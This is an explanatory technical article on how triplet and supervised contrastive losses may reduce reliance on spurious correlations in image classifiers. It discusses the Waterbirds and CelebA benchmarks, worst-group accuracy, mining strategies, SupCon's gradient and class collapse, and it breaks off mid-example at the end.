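# Triplet and supervised contrastive losses as remedies for spurious correlations in classification

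## What is a spurious correlation, and why might a contrastive loss help?

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A classifier that relies on such a link does well on data resembling its training set and fails on examples that break the link. Spurious correlations are common in photographs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) points out that in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of a tench (a freshwater fish) show an angler holding it. The paper also cites a case in which networks meant to recognize pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

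Spurious cues, or cues for short, are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general, such as the flowers, the angler and the metal token. A class feature is one that actually identifies the class, such as the pattern of the butterfly's wings. Much of the research on spurious correlations aims to make a network use class features even when a cue would work almost as well during training. One proposal is to change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Contrastive losses, including the triplet loss and the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), train a network by comparing examples with one another, whereas ordinary training scores each example separately.

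### Waterbirds and its four groups

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. They cut the birds (the class feature) out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds (the cue) from another. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

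A group is the set of all examples with one combination of class and cue, so Waterbirds has four groups. The correlation holds in majority groups but not in minority groups. The table takes group sizes from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on using explanation heatmaps against spurious correlations, and test accuracies from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). The accuracies are for a ResNet-50 image network after ordinary training.

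| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Average, weighted by share | 4,795 | 100% | 97.3% |

The network has an average accuracy of 97.3% but misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land. That group is so small that these errors lower the average by only about 0.3 points. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and zero on both minority groups.

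For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, write it as

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$, $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the table it is 72.6%.

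Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, because otherwise the minority groups would have too few images to measure. They then weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so that the average reflects the training set's skew. Not everyone applies this weighting. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one simple classifier on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.4% with the weighting and 89.0% without it. Its worst-group accuracy was 58.1%. The classifier used the output of CLIP, a network pretrained on a very large number of captioned images, so large-scale pretraining does not by itself close the gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

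One drawback of worst-group accuracy is that someone has to define the groups in advance and label at least some of the data with them. Raising it can also make other useful metrics worse. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision, which is the lowest precision of any class (the share of predictions of that class that are correct).

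### What ordinary training does

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight.

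When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to convergence, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on new waterbirds on land. The network had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covers others like them, so the little weight ERM gives these images explains only part of the error.

The 60.0% is one of several published figures for ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) reports 62.6%, and Liu and colleagues' table above gives 72.6%. Regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, changes the figure much more. With a strong penalty on large weights, the worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network fell to 21.3%, while its average accuracy stayed at 95.7%. If a new method beats ERM by ten points,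 some of that margin may therefore come from the choice of ERM run.

A classification network can be split into an encoder and a head. The encoder is the large part that turns an input into a vector, the embedding. The head is the small classifier, often a single linear layer, that maps the embedding to a class. A spurious cue can cause errors through either part. The encoder may never have learned the class feature, or it may have learned it while the head puts most of its weight on the cue.

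Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on their own versions of Waterbirds. A network trained at the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the same network was shown birds on a plain grey background, its accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network that had never seen a minority example went from 38.4% to 94%. The encoders had therefore learned to represent the birds, even though the heads relied on the background.

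It is less clear how far this generalizes. The encoders had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they presumably already represented many features of birds. In a second experiment without pretraining, the top half of each image held a handwritten digit (the cue) and the bottom half held a harder class feature. The class feature could usually be recovered from the embedding, but not reliably when it was a car or truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, are more pessimistic than Kirichenko and colleagues. They argue that a network learns the cue sooner than the class feature, and that it doesn't learn the class feature once the cue classifies most of a class correctly.

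Even when the embeddings retain the class feature, the spurious cue can dominate their layout. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with ERM on coloured digits. When colour and digit were unrelated, the embeddings depended mainly on the digit. When 95% of the training images had the colour associated with their class, the embeddings depended heavily on colour, even though the network was trained only to predict the digit. A contrastive loss acts on this layout.

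### The other benchmarks

CelebA is a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious cue is gender, since only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. Liu and colleagues' ERM network averaged 95.6% accuracy but recognized only 47.2% of blond men. The problem is concentrated in that group. Dark-haired women also break the correlation, but they are numerous, and the network's accuracy on them was 95.1%.

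Colored MNIST gives each class of handwritten digits its own colour. Zhang and colleagues' version, one of several, has five classes, each a pair of digits. In training, 99.5% of images have their class's colour, while test colours are random. ERM's test accuracy was 20.1% on average, which is what guessing by colour would give, and 0% on the worst group. The similar Biased-MNIST dataset keeps all ten digits as separate classes and ties each to a background colour. In its harder settings, the colour matches the digit in more than 99% of training images.

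In CivilComments, the classifier must label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The cue is a mention of any of eight demographic identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Crossing these with the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Yang and colleagues classify the dataset's problem as uneven numbers of labels and identities, not as a spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels alone does about as well as a method that uses group labels. A gain on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a cue.

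CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford that researchers use for different tasks. Nadir and colleagues use it to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the spurious cue is whether a support device such as a tube is present. Within each class, about 98% of their training scans have the same cue value, and a simple classifier on pretrained embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. Yang and colleagues instead predict whether the scan shows any illness, with race and gender as the attributes, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.

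This literature relies mostly on Waterbirds and CelebA. Both are small problems, with two classes, four groups, and a cue that networks learn very early. Joshi and colleagues built harder datasets with four classes and up to 16 groups, and found that existing methods performed poorly on them.

### Two methods for comparison

Two methods without a contrastive loss serve as baselines. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), from Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, and requires a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues, trains one model, then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

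In Liu and colleagues' comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.6% with ERM, 86.7% with Just Train Twice and 91.4% with Group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.2%, 81.1% and 88.9%. Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels in training, but it uses them to choose its settings on a validation set, a separate sample for choosing between versions of a model. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, without group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 62.5%, below ERM. Many methods described as needing no group labels depend on them in this way.

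### Why compare examples?

Cross-entropy becomes small as soon as the head can separate the classes, whichever feature it uses. Two waterbirds can be far apart in the embedding as long as both fall on the correct side of the boundary. If the background separates 95% of the images, the model can achieve most of the reduction in loss without using any features of the bird.

Comparing examples can give the encoder a more specific training signal than cross-entropy does. For example, the anchor (the example under comparison) might be a mallard on a lake, and the positive (another example of the same class) a gull in a bamboo forest. A loss that pulls their embeddings together penalizes the encoder for representing the background, because the backgrounds differ. The negative (an example of another class) might be a sparrow on the same lake. Pushing its embedding away from the mallard's rewards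 the encoder for representing the bird, because both images share the lake. Zhang and colleagues base their method on this reasoning. Contrastive losses are appealing here because they act directly on the encoder, whereas cross-entropy acts on it only through the classification head.

The example deliberately used a positive from the other background and a negative from the same one, but such pairs are rare. In the Waterbirds training set, two randomly chosen waterbirds share a background about nine times in ten, and a randomly chosen waterbird and landbird have different backgrounds about as often. An encoder that mapped every water scene to one point and every land scene to another would therefore get roughly 90% of both kinds of comparison right without representing the bird at all. Zhang and colleagues suspected that contrastive training that picks pairs by class alone could push examples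 of different classes apart by their backgrounds. Favouring the more informative pairs requires knowing or guessing each picture's background, which the class label does not include.

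## How do the triplet loss and the supervised contrastive loss work?

Both losses depend on how close an example's embedding is to those of other examples. The triplet loss compares an anchor with one positive and one negative example. SupCon compares each anchor with every other example in the batch, the set of examples the network processes in one training step.

### The triplet loss

For an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$, the triplet loss is

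$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least $m$. Otherwise it equals the shortfall.

The idea comes from metric learning, which trains a model so that distance reflects similarity. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) traces it to Weinberger and Saul's method for classifying an example by the labels of its nearest neighbours. That method pulled each example only towards a few neighbours of its own class, chosen before training, so one class could form several separate clusters. In face recognition, all photographs of a person should lie together, so *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) dropped the fixed neighbours and let any two photographs of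 the same person serve as anchor and positive. Its network turns a face into a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. FaceNet uses a margin of 0.2 on the squared Euclidean distance, which runs from 0 to 4 for vectors of this length.

With that margin, and a positive at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor, the position of the negative decides what kind of triplet it is:

| Triplet | $d(a,p)$ | $d(a,n)$ | $d(a,p)-d(a,n)+0.2$ | Loss |
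|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: negative beyond the margin | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Semi-hard: negative farther than the positive, but within the margin | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard: negative closer than the positive | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A network learns from the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment. Mohan, Jawade and colleagues (2023) derive this gradient for the triplet loss in *Deep Metric Learning for Computer Vision*. When the loss is above zero, a training step moves the positive towards the anchor and the negative directly away from it. The anchor moves in the direction that leads from the negative to the positive. In an easy triplet, small movements of the embeddings leave the loss at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the network learns nothing from the three images, although it still has to process them.

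### Choosing the triplets

The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the dataset's size, and a network quickly gets most of them right. It learns very little from these easy triplets. Hermans and colleagues give the example of a network being shown over and over that people in differently coloured clothes are different people. Most practical uses of the triplet loss therefore include mining, a rule for picking triplets the network can still learn from.

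Choosing the hardest triplets in the whole dataset works badly. Computing them is infeasible at scale, and Schroff and colleagues warn that mislabelled and poor-quality images would dominate the selection. They also found that training on the hardest negatives could collapse the model early on, so that every image received the same embedding. They instead used semi-hard mining, which picks negatives that are farther from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin. They applied it within batches of about 1,800 images, with around 40 faces per person, and used every anchor–positive pair in the batch.

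The gradient partly explains the collapse. With squared distances, the push on a negative has size $2\lVert a-n\rVert$, so it weakens as the negative gets closer. In the table, the push is about 1.5 for the semi-hard negative and only 1.1 for the hard one, although the hard one has further to move. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, identify two further problems. First, when embeddings are rescaled to a fixed length, they lie on a sphere. Much of the push on a very close negative points off that sphere, and the rescaling cancels that part. Second, training changes the network's weights, not the embeddings directly, and a change in the weights moves similar images in similar directions. An update that brings the anchor closer to its positive can therefore drag a nearby negative along. For hard triplets, they drop the pull on the positive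 and only push the negative away, which improved image retrieval on datasets with varied classes. One of their examples of a hard negative is a pair of different bird species on similar branches in front of similar backgrounds, comparable to a mallard and a sparrow on the same lake.

Hermans and colleagues proposed a simpler way to avoid the extremes, called batch-hard mining. Each batch contains $P$ randomly chosen classes with $K$ images each. Every image serves as an anchor once, with its farthest positive and its closest negative in the batch:

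$$\sum_{a}\max\Bigl(0,\; m + \max_{p}\, d(a,p) - \min_{n}\, d(a,n)\Bigr).$$

The hardest examples in a small random sample are only moderately hard compared with the whole dataset, so the outliers harm training less. With 32 people and four images of each, batch-hard mining uses 128 triplets. Using every valid triplet, known as batch-all, would give 47,616, most of which soon become easy. Batch-hard mining is still used to recognize people across cameras, for instance in *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026).

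Easy-positive mining instead pairs each anchor with its closest positive in the batch. Xuan, Stylianou and Pless (2019) introduced it in *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* because images of one class can look very different. Their example is ten photographs of cardinals that vary in colouring, background and orientation. They argue that forcing all of them into one tight cluster makes the embedding generalize worse to new classes.

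These rules treat spurious cues differently, although their inventors did not design them with cues in mind. If the embedding depends strongly on the background, the closest positive will usually share the anchor's background, so easy-positive mining rarely brings waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water together. Batch-hard mining favours the farthest positive, which tends to have a different background from the anchor, and the closest negative, which tends to have the same background. These pairs are the informative ones, provided that the batch contains them.

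### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced SupCon as a loss that needs no mining. They take a batch of $N$ labelled images and make two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping or recolouring. All $2N$ copies take a turn as the anchor. The loss for anchor $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{s_{ia}/\tau}},$$

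and the total loss is the sum over all anchors. Its parts are as follows.

- $s_{ip}$ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive $p$, the dot product of their vectors $z_i$ and $z_p$. Normalization first scales every vector to length 1, so this is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for identical ones.
- $P(i)$ is the set of positives: every other copy in the batch with the anchor's label, including the second copy of the anchor's own image. $|P(i)|$ is their number.
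- $A(i)$ is the set of all $2N-1$ other copies, positives and negatives alike.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Khosla and colleagues use 0.1. An example with similarity 0.9 then counts 7.4 times as much in the sum as one with similarity 0.7. At a temperature of 1 it would count only 1.2 times as much.

The fraction inside the logarithm is one positive's share of the anchor's total similarity. The loss falls as the positives' shares grow and the negatives' shares shrink. *SINCERE* (2023) shows that the denominator has three parts: the positive in the numerator, the negatives, and the anchor's other positives. Oddly, this means that in the term for one positive, the other positives count the same way as negatives.

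SupCon takes the logarithm for each positive and then averages, and this order also matters. When Khosla and colleagues averaged first and then took the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. In *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022) offer the explanation that the weaker version only requires one positive to be more similar to the anchor than all the negatives are. If the anchor is a waterbird on water, another waterbird on water can meet that requirement.

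Using many positives also helps. When Khosla and colleagues allowed only one positive per anchor, the second copy of the same image, accuracy was 69.3%. It rose to 76.6% with up to three positives and to 78.5% with no limit, when anchors had 13 positives on average.

### Which examples have the most influence?

Write $q_{ix}$ for example $x$'s share of the anchor's total similarity, the fraction in the formula above. Khosla and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to the anchor's vector is

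$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Bigl[\sum_{p\in P(i)}\Bigl(q_{ip}-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\Bigr)z_p+\sum_{n\in N(i)}q_{in}\,z_n\Bigr],$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of negatives. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative weight pulls the anchor towards an example and a positive weight pushes it away. Normalization adds a further factor. The vectors can only move along the sphere, which multiplies each example's influence by $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, where $s$ is its similarity to the anchor.

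The table applies this to a mallard on a lake, with invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1. The encoder in this example relies a good deal on backgrounds.

| Example | Similarity | Share $q$ | Weight | Influence on the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican on a lake (same-cue positive) | 0.9 | 0.936 | +0.436 | push, 0.19 |
| Gull in a forest (cross-cue positive) | 0.5 | 0.017 | −0.483 | pull, 0.42 |
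| Sparrow on a lake (same-cue negative) | 0.6 | 0.047 | +0.047 | push, 0.04 |
| Sparrow in a forest (cross-cue negative) | 0.1 | 0.0003 | +0.0003 | push, 0.0003 |

Among the positives, the gull has the most influence, and among the negatives, the sparrow on the lake does. Khosla and colleagues call this built-in hard mining: positives far from the anchor and negatives close to it dominate the gradient. They point out that it depends on normalization. Without the factor $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, the pelican and the gull would have nearly equal weights. They overlook a drawback of this factor because they treat a hard negative as one with a similarity near zero. For a negative with a similarity of 0.99, the factor is only 0.14, so SupCon shares the triplet loss's weakness with negatives very close to the anchor.

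The loss also pushes the mallard away from the pelican, even though both are in the same class. This happens because the pelican's share of the similarity is above $1/|P(i)|$, which is one half here, and any positive above that level repels the anchor.

The example makes SupCon look better in one respect than it would on Waterbirds, because half of the positives are cross-cue, while only one waterbird in twenty in Waterbirds is on land. The pull towards any single positive cannot exceed $1/|P(i)|$, so with 19 positives like the pelican and one like the gull, the gull's weight falls from 0.48 to about 0.05. Batch-hard mining would pick the gull as the mallard's only positive and give it all of the pull.

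Negatives lose influence in a similar way. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that the gradient from a hard negative shrinks as the batch and the number of positives grow, because the positives enlarge the denominator. In the table, removing the pelican would raise the share for the sparrow on the lake from 0.05 to 0.73. This effect is likely to be worse on Waterbirds than on ImageNet, because Waterbirds has only two classes, and about three quarters of a random batch are positives for a landbird. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even Khosla and colleagues' batches of 6,144 images held only about six per class.

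### From embeddings to a classifier

Neither loss produces a classifier by itself. FaceNet doesn't need one, because it treats two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings are close enough. For ordinary classification, most work follows a two-step procedure from Khosla and colleagues.

In the first step, the encoder turns an image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A small network called the projection head maps the embedding to 128 numbers, which are used to compute the SupCon loss. The projection head is then discarded. The second step freezes the encoder and trains a linear head on its embeddings with cross-entropy. For a ResNet-50, the first step took 350 passes through the data, while the second needs as few as ten. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure for SupCon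 and the triplet loss, so it is not specific to either loss.

The loss acts on the projected vectors and affects the embedding only indirectly, so the embedding may still contain spurious cues such as the background. The linear head learns from the same skewed data as any ERM classifier, so it can rely on any cues that remain, as the heads in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments did.

It is possible to train everything at once. Khosla and colleagues report roughly the same results when the linear head learns alongside the encoder, as long as the head's gradient stops before it reaches the encoder. The encoder then still learns from the contrastive loss alone. Another variant lets cross-entropy train the encoder too, by minimizing a weighted sum

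$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This brings back the incentive to use any feature that separates the classes, including the cue. Barbano and colleagues tried a small cross-entropy term on datasets with strong cues and found no benefit over training the linear head separately. On those datasets they also left out the projection head and the aggressive image alterations that usually accompany SupCon. Two published results for "SupCon" may therefore come from quite different training recipes.

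### One margin condition behind both losses

Barbano and colleagues show that a single requirement underlies these losses. Let $s(a,x)$ be the similarity between the anchor and another example. Every negative should be less similar to the anchor than the positive is, by at least a margin $\epsilon$:

$$s(a,n)-s(a,p)\le-\epsilon \quad\text{for every negative } n.$$

Penalizing only violations, for one negative at a time, gives the triplet loss, $\max(0,\; s(a,n)-s(a,p)+\epsilon)$. Mohan and colleagues give this as the modern form of the loss for normalized embeddings. It is equivalent to FaceNet's version because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2-2s$, so FaceNet's margin of 0.2 in squared distance is a margin of 0.1 in similarity.

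To reach the other family, Barbano and colleagues consider all negatives $n_1, n_2, \dots$ together and minimize the largest of the numbers $-\epsilon$ and $s(a,n_j)-s(a,p)$. A maximum responds only to its largest entry, so they replace it with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials:

$$\log\Bigl(e^{-\epsilon}+\sum_j e^{s(a,n_j)-s(a,p)}\Bigr)=-\log\frac{e^{s(a,p)}}{e^{s(a,p)-\epsilon}+\sum_j e^{s(a,n_j)}}.$$

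With $\epsilon=0$, and leaving out the temperature, this is InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss with one positive and many negatives. Adding it up over all positives gives a supervised loss, which Barbano and colleagues develop into one of their own (ε-SupInfoNCE), but it does not give SupCon. The denominator of SupCon also contains the other positives, and to obtain those the derivation needs a second condition:

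$$s(a,p_t)-s(a,p_i)\le 0 \quad\text{for every pair of positives } p_t, p_i.$$

The condition applies in both directions, so it can hold only if all positives are equally similar to the anchor. It doesn't involve the negatives. The same result follows from the SupCon formula. The positives' shares add up to at most 1, and the average of their negative logarithms is smallest when the shares are equal. Even then, the loss can't fall below $\log|P(i)|$. Because equal shares minimize the loss, the mallard moved away from the pelican, which was much more similar to it than the gull was.

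Barbano and colleagues add that the condition alone would force all positives to a single point. That is slightly too strong, since points can be equally similar to one another and still be spread out. But one of SupCon's positives is an altered copy of the anchor's own image, so its similarity to the anchor is close to 1. If the other positives have to be as similar to the anchor, the whole class contracts towards one point, which is called class collapse.

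The condition requires a gull in a forest to be as similar to the mallard as a pelican on a lake is, which is in principle what a remedy for spurious correlations needs. Barbano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that it does harm when the cue is strong. They argue that training will mostly align same-cue positives, which is easier, and neglect the cross-cue ones. The gradient supports this only in part. For a given anchor, a distant cross-cue positive has more influence than any single same-cue positive, but its pull becomes weak when such positives are rare. The experimental support is also limited. On Biased-MNIST, a loss without the condition clearly beat one with it only at the most extreme setting, where colour matched the digit in 99.9% of training images. At 99.7% and below, the two were about equal.

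Khosla and colleagues connect the two losses in another way. With one positive and one negative, SupCon becomes

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{(s(a,n)-s(a,p))/\tau}\bigr),$$

which they approximate by a triplet loss with a margin of $2\tau$. At their temperature of 0.1 that is 0.2, the same as FaceNet's margin. The match should not be taken too seriously. The first step of the approximation assumes that the positive is much more similar to the anchor than the negative is, while the second is accurate only when the two are about equally similar. The exact expression has the same shape as the soft-margin triplet loss, which Hermans and colleagues obtained by replacing the cut-off at zero with a smooth curve.

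### Where the losses differ in practice

Arrighi and colleagues describe the triplet loss as local and SupCon as more global. A triplet update separates the anchor from one negative and, as Mohan and colleagues note, does nothing to separate it from the other classes. Over many batches the anchor may end up well separated from all of them, but this isn't guaranteed, and training is slower. SupCon uses the whole batch at every step, so it depends less on a lucky choice of triplet. However, common kinds of pairs largely determine its loss, whereas triplet mining can select a rare pair and give it full weight.

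Once the margin is met, the triplet loss is zero, so a class can keep some internal variety. Schroff and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because photographs of one person in different poses do not all have to land on the same point. But if the background alone satisfies the margin, the encoder learns nothing about the bird from that triplet. SupCon's gradient shrinks but does not reach zero. When a positive is more similar than a negative by 0.1, FaceNet's triplet loss is already zero, but the gradient of SupCon with one positive and one negative is still 27% of its maximum. At a gap of 0.5, it falls to 0.7%. The soft-margin triplet loss behaves the same way, and Hermans and colleagues adopted it because they wanted images of the same person to keep moving closer together. With several positives, SupCon also continues to even out their similarities to the anchor after the negatives are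 far away.

Both losses depend on which examples share a batch. When triplets are mined from a batch, the number of images per class changes how hard the selected pairs are. In Xuan and colleagues' experiments on car photographs, going from two images per class to 16 improved retrieval with easy-positive mining and worsened it with hard-positive mining. SupCon benefits from large batches because they are more likely to contain hard examples. Khosla and colleagues used batches of up to 6,144 images, though they say 2,048 are enough for most purposes. They also reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet with batches of only 256 by keeping 8,192 earlier vectors in memory for comparison.

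On a dataset with a spurious cue, the batch also determines whether any cross-cue pairs are available. If a random batch from Waterbirds contains four waterbirds, the chance that at least one is on land is only about one in five. With 40 waterbirds, the chance is nearly nine in ten, but on average only two of them will be on land.

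## Which features do contrastive losses keep, and which do they discard?

When SupCon reaches its minimum, class collapse is complete, and the embeddings of the training images retain no information about the background. But many different encoders reach this minimum on the training set, and they can embed new images very differently.

### SupCon's minimum on the training set

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out which arrangement of embeddings minimizes the loss. They assumed classes of equal size and an encoder powerful enough to put every training example anywhere on the sphere. They also assumed that the sphere has enough dimensions for all $C$ classes to be equally far apart. Under these assumptions, SupCon reaches its minimum only when each class occupies a single point and the points form a regular simplex centred on the origin.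 The similarity between any two classes is then

$$s=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Two classes lie at opposite ends of the sphere, with a similarity of −1, and three form an equilateral triangle, with a similarity of −0.5. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same collapse for a related supervised loss.

Graf and colleagues proved that, if the length of the embeddings is bounded, cross-entropy and SupCon reach their minimums at the same arrangement, with each class collapsed to a corner of a simplex. Any advantage of SupCon over ERM therefore has to come from how training proceeds. In their experiments, networks trained with SupCon ended up closer to this arrangement and generalized better.

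They also replaced some of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Earlier work had found that with cross-entropy, the time needed to fit the training set grows roughly in proportion to the share of random labels. With SupCon it grew faster, and beyond a certain share the network could not fit the labels within the training budget. This may matter for minority groups, because for an encoder that relies on backgrounds, a waterbird on land is like a mislabelled landbird. SupCon might make such exceptions harder to memorize. But random labels follow no rule, so the experiment can't show whether a network that struggles to memorize exceptions would learn the shape of the bird instead.

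### Identical training embeddings, different encoders

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied what happens on new data, using a model simple enough for proofs. In its basic form, each example is a sum of three features and some noise:

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + s\,\phi_2 v_2 + \rho\,\phi_k v_k + \xi.$$

The vectors $v$ are perpendicular directions, one per feature, and the numbers $\phi$ are the features' strengths. Each of $y$, $s$ and $\rho$ is either 1 or −1. In Xue and colleagues' illustration, $y$ is the class (dog or cat), $s$ is a subclass (fluffy or not), and $\rho$ is an irrelevant feature such as a grass or forest background. Each example has one irrelevant feature, chosen at random from many. The last term, $\xi$, is noise.

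The encoder is linear, $f(x)=Wx+b$, and the loss is the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse than SupCon:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\bigr].$$

Here $x^+$ has the same class as $x$, while $x^-$ is any training example. As with SupCon, every minimizer gives all training examples of a class the same embedding. But Xue and colleagues proved that some minimizers keep the subclass feature, so a linear head could tell fluffy animals from the others almost perfectly on new data.

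This sounds contradictory, but a small invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose the training set contains two dogs. The fluffy one has a speck of brightness 0.1 at pixel $A$, and the short-haired one has a speck of brightness 0.1 at pixel $B$. One output of the encoder is

$$g(x)=s-10A+10B.$$

This is $1-1=0$ for the fluffy dog and $-1+1=0$ for the short-haired dog, so the two get the same value. New dogs have neither speck, so a new fluffy dog gets 1 and a new short-haired dog gets −1. The encoder still represents fluffiness, but accidental details of the training images cancel it out on those images. Xue and colleagues assume that the input has far more dimensions than there are training examples, which ensures that there are enough accidental details for this.

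Such an encoder needs large weights, here 10 and −10, whereas one that ignores fluffiness can set all three weights to zero. Xue and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm minimizer, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, drops the subclass feature, so no linear head can predict the subclass better than chance on new data. Both kinds of minimizer keep the class feature.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find simple solutions, which is known as simplicity bias. If "simple" here means small weights, classes should also collapse on new data. Xue and colleagues present this last step as a conjecture, because nobody has settled what kind of solution gradient descent tends to reach for losses of this form.

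### Features that training learns and then unlearns

Xue and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn the subclass feature early in training if the feature's average value over the dataset is far enough from zero. The weights first align with the direction that dominates the class averages, and a subclass feature with a large average contributes to that direction. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated after 45 passes through the data, but the two subclasses of each class merged with further training.

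Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 with Khosla and colleagues' SupCon loss on CIFAR-100, whose 100 kinds of object are grouped into 20 broader classes. They used only the 20 broad labels for training, and tested at intervals whether a linear head could recover the 100 finer ones. Accuracy on the finer labels rose for about 200 passes through the training data, reaching around 80% for some kinds of object, and then fell, although accuracy on the broad classes never dropped.

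In a related comparison, SupCon's accuracy on the finer labels was 26.1%. Each broad class contains five kinds of object, so a head that always identified the broad class correctly and chose among its five kinds at random would score 20%. SupCon's features kept little of the finer information, at least in a form that a linear head could use.

Xue and colleagues consider this a failure because they want embeddings that also work for finer-grained tasks. The same process could help when the feature is a spurious cue. If the background behaved like fluffiness, the model would first learn it and later merge the embeddings of waterbirds on land with those of waterbirds on water.

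### What changes when the cue goes with the label

Their theorems do not establish that this happens, because they assume a balanced dataset in which every combination of class, subclass and irrelevant feature is equally common. In such a dataset, dogs and cats appear on grass equally often, so the background carries no information about the label, whereas a spurious cue does. Applying the theorems to spurious cues is therefore an extrapolation.

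Another invented example shows why the difference matters. The encoder's single output must be 1 for every waterbird in the training set and −1 for every landbird. The background matches the label in 95% of the images. The background has strength 1, and the bird's shape, which is harder to detect, has strength 0.1. Each image also has a unique noise pattern of strength 1.

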